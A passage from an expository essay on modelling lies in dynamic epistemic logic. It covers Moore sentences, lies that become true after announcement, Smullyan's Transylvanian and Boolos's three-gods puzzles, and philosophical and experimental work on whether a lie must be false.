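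This reasoning does not quite work if Anne is credulous. At (4,3), Bill's lie would have removed all her arrows. She would then have believed everything, including that she knew his number, so she could have "truthfully" said that she knew it, and Bill could not rule out 4. Van Ditmarsch's diagram for this step removes (4,3) anyway. The step is correct if Anne is sceptical, because if she had 4 she would reject Bill's claim, remain unsure between 3 and 5, and could not honestly say that she knew.

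Van Ditmarsch holds that Bill knows Anne's statement is a mistake and not a lie, because of their initial common knowledge. This seems too strong. If Anne had 4 and had caught Bill lying, she could have retaliated by falsely saying that she knew his number. Bill would then have wrongly concluded that she had 2. He knows for certain that her statement is false, but he believes it is an honest mistake only because he trusts her.

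At (2,3) his trust is justified, and he now knows that Anne has 2. He was lying when he told her "I know your number", but her mistake has made that statement true.

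## Lies about beliefs and lies that become true

Bill's lie could become true because it was about what he knew. Announcements in these logics change beliefs but not basic facts, so a lie that the bridge is open stays false no matter how many travellers believe it. Telling a lie about beliefs, however, may change the beliefs that determine whether it is true.

Such a lie starts out false, whereas an accidentally true lie is true before anyone hears it.

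### The Moore sentence

The best-known statement that changes its own truth value is true before it is announced and false afterwards. Suppose the bridge is open and somebody tells a traveller who is unsure whether it is, "The bridge is open and you don't believe it." The formula is p ∧ ¬B_bp. In the two-world model it is true at *open* and false at *closed*, so the traveller loses his arrows to *closed* and comes to believe p. The whole statement is now false because its second half is false.

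Logicians call this the Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed in 1942 how absurd it would be to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." In KD45 no agent can believe a Moore sentence. An agent who believed p ∧ ¬Bp would believe p and also believe that she did not believe it. But by introspection she would also believe that she believed p, so her beliefs would be inconsistent.

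Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, shows that this argument requires more than consistency. If an agent's only arrow from s leads to t, her only arrow from t leads to s, and p is true only at t, then her beliefs are consistent but not introspective, and she believes the Moore sentence at s. Yamada also proves that in KD45 a statement φ is impossible to believe exactly when it is equivalent to φ ∧ ¬Bφ.

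With two agents, one may be able to believe a statement that the other cannot. A guard might tell the traveller, "I believe that the bridge is open, but you don't believe that I do." This may be true, and the guard may believe it, but the traveller can never believe it.

The Moore sentence also complicates the idea of a successful lie. In an example from van Ditmarsch, it is not raining in Seville, and someone tells you, "You don't know that it is raining in Seville!" You are deceived if you now believe that it is raining, but you cannot believe the whole statement, because it includes the claim that you don't know about the rain. Van Ditmarsch therefore counts the lie as successful if the listener believes p (here, that it is raining), even if he doesn't believe the rest.

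A lie of the form p ∧ ¬B_bp never becomes true. Once the traveller has heard it, all his remaining arrows lead to worlds where p is true, so he believes p. This makes p ∧ ¬B_bp false whatever the state of the bridge.

### Three lies on the two-world model

Ågotnes and colleagues study the opposite change, from false to true. They leave the speaker out, use arrow elimination, and look for formulas that satisfy:

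¬φ → [‡φ]φ

Three of their examples show how differently such lies can work. The traveller starts with arrows from each world to both worlds. The table gives the truth value of each statement before and after he hears it, and includes the Moore sentence for comparison.

| Statement | At *open* | At *closed* | His arrows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ∧ ¬B_bp | true, then false | false, then false | to *open* |
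| p ∧ B_bp | false, then true | false, then false | none |
| B_bp | false, then true | false, then true | none |
| p ∨ B_bp | true, then true | false, then true | to *open* |

The statement p ∧ B_bp means "the bridge is open and you believe it". The traveller is unsure whether the bridge is open, so the statement is false at both worlds, and hearing it removes all his arrows. He then believes everything, including p, so the statement becomes true if the bridge is open. If the bridge is closed, the statement stays false because p is false.

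The simpler statement B_bp, "you believe that the bridge is open", becomes true at both worlds, as it does in every KD45 model where it starts out false. But the traveller again ends up with no arrows, because by introspection he was already certain that he did not believe p, and the announcement contradicted this. He now believes that the bridge is open only because he believes everything.

The most interesting of the three is p ∨ B_bp, "either the bridge is open or you believe that it is". It is false at *closed*. When the traveller hears it, he loses his arrows to *closed* and comes to believe that the bridge is open. This belief is false, but it makes the statement true, and his beliefs remain consistent.

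This works in every KD45 model. Suppose p ∨ B_bp is false at s, so p is false and the traveller does not believe it. By introspection, B_bp is also false at every world he considers possible, so among those worlds the statement is true only where p is true. After the announcement his arrows lead only to worlds where p is true, so he believes p. If he considered at least one such world possible beforehand, he keeps an arrow and his beliefs remain consistent. Ågotnes and colleagues call a lie "believable" when the listener considers its content possible.

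In stories, lies usually come true because the facts change. Ågotnes and colleagues adapt a Chinese folktale in which Yingtai and Shanbo would each go to a party only if the other did. Neither plans to go, but Mei privately tells each that the other is coming, so both decide to go and both lies come true. Modelling this requires private announcements followed by events that change who is going.

They also discuss the general Pang Juan, who found the words "Pang Juan dies under this tree" carved on a tree at night. He lit a torch to read them, and the enemy soldiers waiting nearby attacked. The words came true, but Ågotnes and colleagues do not think that their content caused his death. The torch gave away his position, and he would have died anyway if the carving had been about something else.

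### Four classes

The content of an announcement may start out true or false, and the announcement can preserve or reverse that truth value, which gives four classes of formulas. The third column lists the truth values before and after the announcement, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Class | Condition | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | φ → [‡φ]φ | 11 | p |
| Self-refuting | φ → [‡φ]¬φ | 10 | p ∧ ¬B_bp |
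| Becoming true | ¬φ → [‡φ]φ | 01 | p ∨ B_bp |
| Remaining false | ¬φ → [‡φ]¬φ | 00 | p |

A formula belongs to a class if it meets that class's condition in every model. Ågotnes and colleagues call formulas in the last class "impossible lies", meaning lies that cannot become true. The name is a little misleading, since most everyday lies are of this kind.

The same formula can belong to two classes, because two of the conditions concern true announcements and the other two concern false ones. A basic fact p, for example, is successful and also remains false after a false announcement. The Moore sentence is self-refuting and also remains false, while p ∨ B_bp is successful and becomes true. The paper lists ¬B_bp in one place among the lies that become true and in another among those that remain false. The second is correct, because if the traveller believes p, losing arrows cannot stop him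 from believing it.

Ågotnes and colleagues once suspected that every formula in the "becoming true" class was also successful, but they found a counterexample that translates as "your beliefs are inconsistent, or the bridge is open and you are unsure about it, or the bridge is closed and you believe that it is open". At *closed* in the two-world model, this is false, but hearing it persuades the traveller that the bridge is open, which makes the last clause true. At *open*, it is true at first, and the same change in his beliefs makes it false.

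### Recognising a lie that will become true

Lies that always become true depend on introspection. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that in K, which does not assume introspection, no formula that can be false always becomes true when announced. If φ always becomes true when announced, it must already be true at any world with no arrows leaving it, because the announcement changes nothing there. At a world whose arrows all lead to worlds of that kind, φ is true at the end of every arrow, so announcing it deletes none of them and φ must be true there too. By the same reasoning, φ is true wherever the paths of arrows have a limited length. A formula can only describe paths up to some fixed length, so if φ were false anywhere, it would also be false at a world with short paths, which is impossible.

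For a single listener in KD45, "Subjective and Objective Lies in Dynamic Epistemic Logic" gives a test for lies that become true, based on the form of the formula. In this setting, every formula is equivalent to a disjunction in which each part combines basic facts, things the listener believes and things he considers possible, without any beliefs about beliefs. An announcement cannot change the facts, and because it only deletes arrows in the model, it cannot make him consider anything new possible. A false statement can therefore become true only if he acquires new beliefs.

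The test is whether there can be a situation where φ is false, the listener considers φ possible, and he does not acquire the beliefs that would make it true. If there can, φ has what the paper calls a disjunctive lying form. Despite the name, the believable lies that always become true are the formulas that are not equivalent to one of these forms. For example, p ∧ B_bp does not always become true. Suppose p means that a bridge is open, and traveller b wrongly believes p. He considers the formula possible, but it stays false after he hears it because the bridge is still closed.

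Ågotnes and colleagues adapted this method from Holliday and Icard, who in 2010 characterised the successful and self-refuting formulas for one agent. According to *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012), Holliday and Icard traced every unsuccessful formula to a Moorean sentence. They also found that joining two successful formulas with "or" can produce an unsuccessful one. Their method relies on removing beliefs about beliefs, which is not always possible with several agents. Ågotnes and colleagues knew of no characterisation for that case, although researchers had long looked for one.

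A simpler test applies if the speaker can repeat the lie. With one listener in K45, *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* proves that a false φ always becomes true after enough repetitions exactly when B_bφ → φ is valid, meaning that b's belief in φ is enough to make it true. The formula p ∨ B_bp passes because if b believes it, b also believes p. With several listeners, the corresponding condition, that common belief in φ makes φ true, is necessary but not sufficient. Some formulas that meet it can stay false through any finite number of announcements.

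### Repeating the announcement

We can write the effect of repeating an announcement as a longer string of 0s and 1s. For example, the string 011 means that φ is false at first and true after each of the first two announcements.

Ågotnes and colleagues first show that any infinite string can occur. Their model has a starting world with one branch of every finite length, and their formula is false at the end of each branch, so each announcement shortens all the branches by one step. The formula's truth value at the starting world depends on whether p is true at the end of the branch that currently has length one. By choosing where p is true, they can make the formula's truth values follow any string, including one that alternates forever.

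They adapt this construction to KD45 by using two agents, since one would not be enough. A single listener's arrows all lead to the same set of worlds, and each announcement has the same effect on worlds with the same basic facts. Since a formula contains only finitely many basic facts, the announcements can remove only finitely many kinds of world before his beliefs settle.

A related effect occurs in S5, where nobody can announce a falsehood. Imagine infinitely many children with mud on their heads, none of whom knows it. Each time nobody steps forward, it becomes common knowledge that at least one more child is muddy. This minimum number therefore alternates between odd and even forever. The statement that it is odd keeps changing truth value, while the repeated announcement does not.

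It is much harder to find a formula that follows the same string in every model where it starts with the right value. Ågotnes and colleagues conjectured which strings are possible. Their list included 010, which they expected to continue as 010101…, and they expected 10, 100, 1000 and so on to describe different classes of formulas.

### The corrected classification

Yamada disproved this conjecture in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* and worked out the correct list, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The table shows which guarantees exist in each logic, excluding formulas that never take the first value in the string.

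| String | What repetition guarantees | K45 | KD45, one agent | KD45, several agents, and S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111… | true for good | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | false after one announcement, nothing further | no | yes | yes |
| 1000… | false for good | yes | yes | yes |
| 1011… | false once, then true for good | no | yes | yes |
| 000… | false for good | yes | yes | yes |
| k zeros (k ≥ 2) | false for k − 1 announcements, nothing further | no | no | yes |
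| 0, then k ones (k ≥ 1) | true for k announcements, nothing further | yes | yes | yes |
| 0111… | true for good | yes | yes | yes |

In K45, the string 010 is missing because a formula that always went from false to true and back to false would have to repeat the cycle forever. But if a formula can behave this way at all, it can do so in a finite model, where announcements can remove only finitely many arrows. Yamada needs longer arguments to rule it out for S5 and for KD45 with several agents, where an announcement can produce a model outside the class.

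The strings beginning with 100 all belong together because two announcements of a self-refuting φ remove every arrow, after which nothing can change. An arrow survives two announcements only if φ was true at the world it leads to both before and after the first announcement, and there are no such worlds if φ is self-refuting. For example, a traveller who hears the Moore sentence once believes that the bridge is open, and if he hears it again he believes everything.

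His inconsistency can also make a statement true again, which is how 1011… arises. One example is "the bridge is open and you are unsure about it, or your beliefs are inconsistent". If this is true at first, the first announcement removes the traveller's doubt and makes it false. The second removes his remaining arrows, so the last clause becomes true and stays true.

A formula φ is successful if announcing it never makes it false where it was true. A second announcement then deletes no arrows that the first one left, so a true φ stays true however often the speaker repeats it. A formula that becomes true through a false announcement may later become false again, and Yamada concludes that "truths created by lying are fragile". For every k, Yamada constructs a formula that always becomes true when announced while false and stays true for k announcements, but may be false after the next. Each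 announcement shortens the listener's list of possibilities. The formula is false when the list is complete and again when only two kinds of world are left.

### Putting the speaker back

All these results concern objective lies. Ågotnes and colleagues reached their condition by simplifying the formula for a successful lie that we met earlier:

B_a¬φ → [‡B_aφ]B_bB_aφ

Without the speaker, this becomes ¬φ → [‡φ]B_bφ. They then assume that b can tell all worlds apart, which makes B_bφ equivalent to φ, and arrive at ¬φ → [‡φ]φ. They call this last step small, but it changes the subject from whether the listener is deceived to whether the lie comes true. If φ is the basic fact p, for example, ¬p → [‡p]B_bp is valid but ¬p → [‡p]p is not.

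The step's justification also fails once somebody lies. A false announcement makes such an agent believe everything, as it does the all-seeing agent g, so B_bφ is no longer equivalent to φ.

Dropping the speaker also hides how much depends on the listener's trust in her judgment. Suppose that a guard who knows the bridge is closed tells a traveller, "either the bridge is open or you believe that it is", as a subjective lie in agent announcement logic. If the traveller is sure that the guard knows whether the bridge is open, he comes to believe that it is, and the guard's lie becomes true. The guard knows this, so she would be telling the truth if she repeated the sentence.

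A traveller who considers all six worlds of the larger model possible stays unsure, as he did when she said only that the bridge was open. Her lie therefore remains false. So a formula that always becomes true as an objective lie may not become true when a speaker inside the model says it.

A guard who is wrong about the bridge can mistake one kind of "true lie" for the other. Suppose that the bridge is open, she thinks it is closed, and she says the same sentence to the traveller who trusts her judgment. Her statement is true from the start because the bridge is open, so she has told an accidentally true lie. But at the only world she considers possible, the bridge is closed and the traveller has just come to believe that it is open, so she thinks she has told a lie that has become true.

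## Speakers who always lie: knights, knaves and the mistaken liar

So far, speakers have decided for each statement separately whether to lie. In the island puzzles that the words "subjective" and "objective" come from, some speakers always lie, and the listener has to work out which ones. If these speakers can also be mistaken, the two definitions of a lie classify different people as liars.

### Transylvania

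The logician Raymond Smullyan (1978), in *What Is the Name of This Book?*, sets some of his puzzles in a Transylvania inhabited by humans and vampires. Humans say what they believe and vampires say the opposite. Half the inhabitants are sane and right about everything. The other half are insane, which means that they believe every false proposition and no true one. Each of the four types makes only one kind of statement:

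| Type | Everything she says is | "Are you sane?" | "Are you human?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sane human | an honest truth | yes | yes |
| Insane human | an honest mistake | yes | no |
| Sane vampire | a plain lie | no | yes |
| Insane vampire | an accidentally true lie | no | no |

These are four of the six cases from the opening section. The two kinds of bluff are missing because every Transylvanian has an opinion about everything.

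An insane vampire believes that two plus two is not four, so she lies by saying that it is. All her lies are subjective and none are objective, while an insane human tells only objective lies because he believes the false things he says. Smullyan calls sane humans and insane vampires "reliable" because their statements are true, but he does not think reliable people are always honest. Earlier in the book he defines lying as saying what one believes to be false, which makes all the vampires liars.

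The last two columns show that asking speakers whether they are sane separates humans from vampires, while asking whether they are human separates the sane from the insane.

Every Transylvanian believes that she is sane. The sane are right about this, and the insane are wrong, as they are about everything. Her answer to "Are you sane?" therefore depends only on whether she says what she believes, so humans say yes and vampires say no.

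The answer to "Are you human?" depends on the speaker's type. A sane human knows she is human and says yes. An insane human thinks she is a vampire and honestly says no. A sane vampire knows she is a vampire and lies, so she says yes. An insane vampire thinks she is human and lies about that, so she says no.

We can get both results from one formula. Let h be "you are human" and s be "you are sane". A mistake reverses the answer once and a lie reverses it once, so a speaker who does both ends up with the true answer. A Transylvanian thus says yes to φ exactly when this is true:

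φ ↔ (h ↔ s)

If φ is s, the formula reduces to h, and if φ is h, it reduces to s. If φ is h ↔ s, which means that the speaker is reliable, the formula is always true, so all four types claim to be reliable. If the visitor asks a question whose answer he already knows, such as whether two plus two is four, he learns only whether h ↔ s is true. From this he can find out that the speaker's statements are false, but not whether she is lying or insane.

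### Being wrong about one's own mind

A guard in KD45 can be wrong about the bridge but not about what she believes, whereas insane Transylvanians are wrong about both. If an insane human believes that the bridge is open, she also believes that she doesn't believe it, which violates positive introspection. If she doesn't believe something, she believes that she does, which violates negative introspection.

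As a result, a Transylvanian believes that she believes φ exactly when φ is true. This is obvious if she is sane. If she is insane and φ is true, she does not believe φ, so she wrongly believes that she does. Smullyan concludes that when a human says "I believe that φ", φ is true, and when a vampire says it, φ is false, whether or not the speaker is sane.

*Murder at the Asylum* (2018), a puzzle written for the MIT Mystery Hunt in Smullyan's memory, uses this to distinguish insane truth-tellers from sane liars. In its asylum the doctors are sane and the patients are not. A detective can ask people "Are you a patient?" and then "Do you believe that you are a patient?" If nobody's honesty or sanity changes between questions, the answers are:

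- Sane truth-teller: no, no
- Sane liar: yes, yes
- Insane truth-teller: no, yes
- Insane liar: yes, no

The paper's short summary table swaps the two liars' answers to the second question, but its explanation and its longer table have them right.

The method does not work on KD45 speakers. Suppose a guard has an opinion about whether the bridge is open, and we ask her whether it is open and then whether she believes it is open. By introspection, she believes it is open exactly when she believes that she believes it. If she is honest, she gives the same answer to both questions. If she always lies, her two answers also match, but both are the opposite of what she believes. Comparing her answers therefore never reveals that she is mistaken.

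The KD45 counterpart of "Are you sane?" is "Are you right about the bridge?" A guard who believes p also believes that she believes it, so she believes that she is right, and the same holds for ¬p. A guard with an opinion will therefore say yes if she is honest and no if she always lies, even if she is mistaken about the bridge. Asking "Are you honest?" does not help, because a guard who knows her own policy will say yes whether she is honest or always lies. The corresponding question in Transylvania worked only because the insane did not know whether they were human or vampire.

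Insane Transylvanians also differ from KD45 agents in a more basic way, because they disbelieve every tautology. An agent in a model with arrows believes every tautology however the arrows are arranged, so no such model can represent an insane Transylvanian, even if the logic drops introspection.

For the puzzles to be solvable, the insane people in them must believe the exact negation of each truth. *Murder at the Asylum* points out that a liar who merely believed that two plus two was five could lie by saying that it was six or by saying that it was four. The first statement is false and the second is true, so a listener could conclude nothing.

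### Types as preconditions

To reason about such people in dynamic epistemic logic, we need formulas that express who is a liar. In *Diversity of Agents and their Interaction*, Liu (2007) added the predicates T(a), "a is a truth-teller", and L(a), "a is a liar". A truth-teller can say something if and only if it is true, and a liar can say something if and only if it is false.

It follows that nobody can say "I am a liar", because the statement would be false if a truth-teller said it and true if a liar did. This result depends on the objective definition. In Transylvania, an insane human can say "I am a vampire" because she believes it, but no Transylvanian can say "I am unreliable".

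Liu applies the result to a puzzle about two islanders, Aurora and Boniface. A visitor asks Aurora what type she is but does not hear her answer. Boniface then tells him, "Aurora said that she is a liar." Nobody can say that, so Boniface is lying. Liu also concludes that Aurora is a truth-teller, but this doesn't follow, because she must have said that she was a truth-teller and a liar would have said the same.

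Liu and Wang generalized the idea by letting other necessary conditions for saying φ define a type too. The main conditions, given in the opening section, are φ for the objective truth-teller, ¬φ for the objective liar, K_iφ for the subjective truth-teller and K_i¬φ for the subjective liar. HSE's handout also lists a "Gricean" truth-teller, who says φ only if she knows it and knows that somebody in the group doesn't.

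The bluffer's condition is ⊤, a tautology, so she can say anything at any time. Unlike a bluffer in van Ditmarsch's sense, she may also say things she knows to be true or false. A subjective bluffer would have the condition K_i⊤, but every agent knows every tautology, so this is equivalent to ⊤ and there is no separate subjective bluffer.

Each world in the models specifies the basic facts and every agent's type. When agent a says φ, the update deletes every world where a's type would not have allowed her to say it. Suppose a traveller doesn't know whether the bridge is open, or whether the guard is an objective truth-teller or an objective liar, so he considers four worlds possible. If the guard says the bridge is open, two worlds remain: one where she is a truth-teller and it is open, and one where she is a liar and it is closed.

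This is state elimination, which makes lying impossible in public announcement logic. Here it can handle lies because the actual world always meets the condition for the speaker's actual type, so the update never deletes that world. But the listener takes the possibility of lying into account from the start, so he is not deceived, and everything he comes to believe is true.

A longer example from the handout shows how much he can learn. Three islanders are each a truth-teller or a liar, which gives eight worlds. The first says that the second is a liar, which leaves the four worlds where those two are of different types. The second says that the third is a liar, which leaves two worlds, one where only the second tells the truth and one where only the second lies. The third then says that the first two are both liars. This is false in both worlds, so the third must be a liar, and only the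 second tells the truth.

### The Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever

The logician George Boolos published a much harder puzzle of this kind in 1996, crediting Smullyan with the original idea. *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) restates it. Three gods, A, B and C, are called True, False and Random, in an unknown order. True always speaks truly, False always speaks falsely, and Random speaks truly or falsely at random. We must find out which god is which by asking three yes-no questions, each put to one god. The gods understand English but answer "da" or "ja". One of these words means yes and the other means no, but we don't know which.

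At least three ordinary questions are necessary, because the gods can be arranged in six ways and two yes-no answers distinguish only four. *A logical treatment of noise* (2022) adds that we cannot also expect to learn what "ja" means, because that would double the possibilities to twelve, and three answers distinguish only eight.

In Boolos's puzzle, a coin flip in Random's head determines whether Random speaks truly or falsely. Rabern and Rabern show that this makes the puzzle too easy, since a suitable question gets useful information even from Random. In their corrected version, the coin flip determines whether Random says "da" or "ja", which makes Random a bluffer in Liu and Wang's sense.

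The solution relies on asking a question q indirectly: "If I asked you q, would you say 'ja'?" If the correct answer to q is yes, both True and False respond "ja", whatever it means:

| God | "Ja" means | Would answer q with | So the correct answer is | Responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | ja | yes | ja |
| True | no | da | no | ja |
| False | yes | da | no | ja |
| False | no | ja | yes | ja |

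If the correct answer to q is no, both respond "da", by the same reasoning. We can now find all three gods, putting each question in this indirect form:

1. Ask B whether A is Random. If B responds "ja", then either B is Random or A is, so C is not. If B responds "da", then either B is Random or A is not, so in both cases A is not.
2. Ask the god who is definitely not Random whether that god is True.
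3. Ask the same god whether B is Random.

Smullyan had already used similar methods. In his puzzle about Dracula's castle, a visitor meets Transylvanians who may be vampires, may be insane, and answer only "Bal" or "Da", and he doesn't know which word means yes. He can ask, "Is φ true if and only if you would answer 'Bal' to whether two plus two is four?" The reply is "Bal" exactly when φ is true. The lies, the delusions and the unknown language together reverse either every answer or none, and the question cancels out any reversal. The visitor therefore learns whether φ is true without learning whether the speaker is lying, mistaken or neither.

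Liu and Wang add questions to their logic. When someone asks a god whether φ, the logic records that this god must now say either φ or ¬φ. It can also express indirect questions, which ask what a god would answer. Liu and Wang use the logic to formalise the puzzle and verify a classic solution.

The solution works for objective types regardless of what the gods know, because their answers depend only on the facts. It also works for subjective types if each god knows who the others are and what "ja" means. Every relevant statement is then true exactly when a god knows it, so the subjective and objective conditions coincide.

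### Gods who do not know one another's types

Suppose that True and False are subjective types, and that each god knows only her own type. True says only what she knows to be true, and False says only what she knows to be false. The usual solution then fails at the first question. If B is True or False, she doesn't know whether A is Random, so she can say neither yes nor no.

Liu and Wang prove that no other solution exists, however many questions we ask. They require that a god can always answer the question put to her, so True and False must know the answer. Their proof first lets the questioner, D, know that "ja" means yes, since any solution that works without this information would also work with it.

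The six possible worlds are TFR, TRF, FTR, FRT, RTF and RFT, where the letters give the types of A, B and C in order. A question is useful only if each answer would rule out at least one world, because otherwise D might get an answer that rules out nothing.

Suppose D's first useful question is to A. If A is True, she can't tell TFR from TRF, so she gives the same answer in both. If she is False, she likewise gives the same answer in FTR and FRT. If she is Random, she might give either answer, so neither answer rules out RTF or RFT. For both answers to rule something out, True and False must answer differently. One answer then eliminates the two worlds where A is True, and the other eliminates the two where she is False. For example, if D asks "Are you Random?", True says no and False says yes.

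If the answer leaves FTR, FRT, RTF and RFT possible, another question to A would be useless. False would give the same answer in FTR and FRT, so if A gives that answer, D can't distinguish these two cases or rule out that A is Random. The same argument applies to any god who D already knows is not True, or is not False.

D therefore has to ask B or C, and the two cases are alike. If he asks B, a useful question again has one answer that eliminates the worlds where B is True and one that eliminates the world where she is False:

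- Without the worlds where B is True, FRT and RFT remain. D knows that C is True, but not which of A and B is Random. C doesn't know either, so she can't tell him. A and B both know by now, but Random can give any answer that False would give.
- Without the world where B is False, FTR, FRT and RTF remain. C could still be any of the three types, so D can ask her one more useful question. Her answer will eliminate either FRT or RTF. Two worlds remain, and D is stuck as before.

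The argument is the same if A's first answer eliminates the worlds where she is False. No sequence of questions guarantees success, though D might succeed by luck, for example if Random says that two plus two is five when the only other possibility is that she is True. The gods in this proof hear one another's answers and learn from them. Liu and Wang conjecture that D would do no better by questioning them privately.

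Neither change alone would make the puzzle unsolvable. An objective True would give the correct answer even if she did not know whether B was Random. A subjective True who knew the other gods' types could report them. With both changes, D may identify an honest god who does not know enough to help him.

The result also depends on requiring every question to have an answer. Rabern and Rabern solve Boolos's original puzzle in two questions by asking some that a god cannot answer consistently. The god's head then explodes, which gives a third possible outcome. Wheeler and Barahona, in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions*, discuss a later version by Uzquiano that does need three. If the subjective gods could stay silent, D could identify them in three questions. D could toss a coin where nobody could see it and ask A, and then B, how it had landed.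 True and False would have to stay silent, while Random would answer, so D would know which god was Random. A third question, to one of the other two, would show which was True and which was False.

These gods may be ignorant, but they are never wrong, since their types depend on knowledge. If we replaced knowledge with belief, a god could answer whenever she had an opinion, but D could no longer rely on her answers. Suppose D has established that C is False, and C wrongly believes that B is Random. When asked whether B is Random, C lies by saying no, but her answer happens to be true. D expects a falsehood, so he wrongly concludes that B is Random.

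## Which of the two is lying? Arguments and experiments

Subjectivists say that the god False lied when she mistakenly told D the truth, because lying only requires asserting something one believes to be false. Objectivists say that she did not lie, because the assertion must also be false. Researchers have asked more than two thousand people about such cases.

Objectivism matches neither of the logicians' operators, because it requires both of their preconditions, ¬φ ∧ B_a¬φ. The logicians' objective lie, which requires only ¬φ, has few defenders among philosophers. Wiegmann and Viebahn mention Sweetser, who in 1987 took actual falsity to be the only requirement.

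The subjective view goes back to Augustine, who wrote that a person may "say a true thing and yet lie", because we should judge liars by what is in their minds, regardless of the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition in a form derived from this view: to lie is to make a statement to another person, believing it false and intending that person to believe it true. The Oxford English Dictionary, by contrast, defines lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive.

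### Three arguments for requiring falsity

Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow* (2019), give three reasons to connect lying with falsity. If we hear that someone lied about where Smith was and was believed, we conclude that her audience is wrong about where he was. If somebody accuses you of lying, showing that what you said was true seems to clear you. Finally, they argue that the famous paradox "I am lying right now" would not be a paradox if lies could be true, since a speaker could then truthfully report that she was lying.

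Subjectivists can explain the first two by pointing out that people are usually right about the things they lie about, so we can safely guess that a lie is false even though the definition doesn't require it. Proving that a statement was true also removes the usual evidence that the speaker believed otherwise. But if the guard admits that she thought the bridge was closed when she called it open, the truth of her statement no longer seems to clear her completely.

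The third argument fails for speakers whose beliefs obey KD45. On the subjective view, "I am lying right now" means roughly "I believe that what I am saying is false". Call this sentence φ, so that φ is true exactly when B_a¬φ is, and suppose the speaker understands this.

- If φ is true, she believes ¬φ. By introspection she believes that she believes ¬φ, which amounts to believing φ, so her beliefs are inconsistent.
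- If φ is false, she doesn't believe ¬φ. By introspection she believes that she doesn't, which amounts to believing ¬φ, so she believes it after all.

Neither case is possible for a consistent speaker who knows her own mind. The paradox therefore arises on the subjective view too.

### Adding words that change nothing

Wiegmann and Viebahn argue for subjectivism by comparing pairs of statements. Adam wants to watch a film with Berta, but she would rather visit a national park if it isn't raining there. Adam's weather app shows no rain, so he tells her that it is raining. The app is faulty, and it really is raining. Compare three things he might have said:

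1. It is raining.
2. It is raining, and I believe it is.
3. It is raining, and I don't believe it isn't.

The extra words sound redundant, because anyone who says that it is raining already presents himself as believing it, so it would be strange if they decided whether Adam lied. On the subjective view, he lies in all three cases, since he believes all three sentences to be false. On the objective view, the extra words do matter. Sentence 1 is true, so it is not a lie, but sentences 2 and 3 are false because they misreport Adam's beliefs, so he lies by saying them.

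An objectivist might reply that nobody talks like this and that a definition of lying needn't cover such odd sentences. Wiegmann and Viebahn answer that clumsy sentences can still be lies. If Adam spoke poor English and said "Raining it is" on a day he correctly believed to be dry, he would be lying. Splitting the original sentences in two can also remove the oddness. They concede that one reviewer did not share their intuition about the pairs, and that only an experiment could show how common that intuition is.

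The argument also works against the subjective view. Suppose that Adam has not looked at his app and has no idea what the weather is like. Like the guard who is unsure about the bridge, he is bluffing if he says sentence 1 but lying if he says sentence 2, so the redundant words turn a bluff into a lie.

Sentence 3 avoids this problem. If Adam is unsure about the rain, he has no opinion about sentence 3 either, so he is bluffing whether he says sentence 1 or sentence 3. A subjectivist could therefore rely on sentence 3 alone. Another solution is to count any assertion the speaker does not believe as a lie, with the precondition ¬B_aφ. In KD45 this condition gives the same result for all three sentences, but it makes every bluff a lie. Some philosophers accept this consequence. Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people lie when they assert something without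 qualification while agnostic about its truth.

### Trying to lie and failing

Objectivists say that Adam tried to lie and failed. They then have to explain why so many people say that he lied. Jesper Kallestrup, who defended objectivism in 2023, suggests that people confuse lying with trying to lie because a speaker can't tell the two apart.

Subjectivists reply that people have no trouble recognising other failed attempts to lie. Suppose Xenia is on holiday in terrible weather and types a message telling Zara the weather is great. The app crashes before sending it, but Xenia doesn't notice, so from her point of view she has lied. Yet it seems clear that she only tried to, since Zara never received the message.

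Agent announcement logic cannot model Xenia's mistake, because its speakers always know which announcement they are making. To model it, we would need another event in which Zara receives nothing but Xenia believes the event is the lie ¡_a. Her case also weakens a popular argument for subjectivism, that whether someone lies should not depend on luck, because a software fault can prevent a lie on either view.

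Other examples leave the facts open. A customer in an antiques shop thinks a sketch might be by Lyonel Feininger. The dealer believes it isn't, but says it is to get a higher price. Most of us would say, without first asking who drew the sketch, that the dealer lied, although on the objective view whether he lied depends on who drew it. An objectivist could respond that we assume dealers know their stock. That is plausible here, but it doesn't explain why it sounds wrong to say, "We know he was trying to deceive her with something he thought was false, but did he lie?"

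### Asking people whether Jacob lied

These arguments rely mostly on philosophers' own intuitions, but in 1981 Linda Coleman and Paul Kay collected other people's. As Icard recounts, they asked participants to rate statements in eight stories from 1 ("very sure non-lie") to 7 ("very sure lie"). A deceptive statement that was false scored 6.96 on average. One that was true but that the speaker believed to be false scored 5.16, still on the "lie" side of the scale.

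Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying* (2015), objected that the stories differed in more than the truth of the statement and that the participants knew the purpose of the study. Their first experiment, with 170 US residents, used a story close to Sartre's *The Wall*. Federal agents are looking for Mary, who has exposed government corruption, and they ask her friend Jacob where she is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is at the grocery store. In one version he tries to protect her by saying that she is at the grocery store, an accidentally true lie. In the other he makes an honest mistake by saying that she is at her brother's house.

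Half of the participants judged whether Jacob had lied, and the rest judged whether he had told the truth. If "didn't tell the truth" counts as "lied", 78% said he lied when his statement was dishonest but true, and 8% when it was honest but false. A replication with 149 people and a seven-point scale gave averages of 5.59 and 2.53, respectively.

The 8% figure is evidence against the view that the logicians' objective lie captures the ordinary meaning of the word. The precondition ¬φ includes honest mistakes, which hardly anyone called lies, and excludes accidentally true lies, which most people did call lies.

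### Changing the answers

Turri and Turri questioned the 78% result. They suspected that some participants had answered from the perspective of Jacob, who thought he was lying. Others might have said "lied" to show that they disapproved of what he did. Turri and Turri therefore ran two more experiments in which participants acknowledged Jacob's intention whichever answer they chose.

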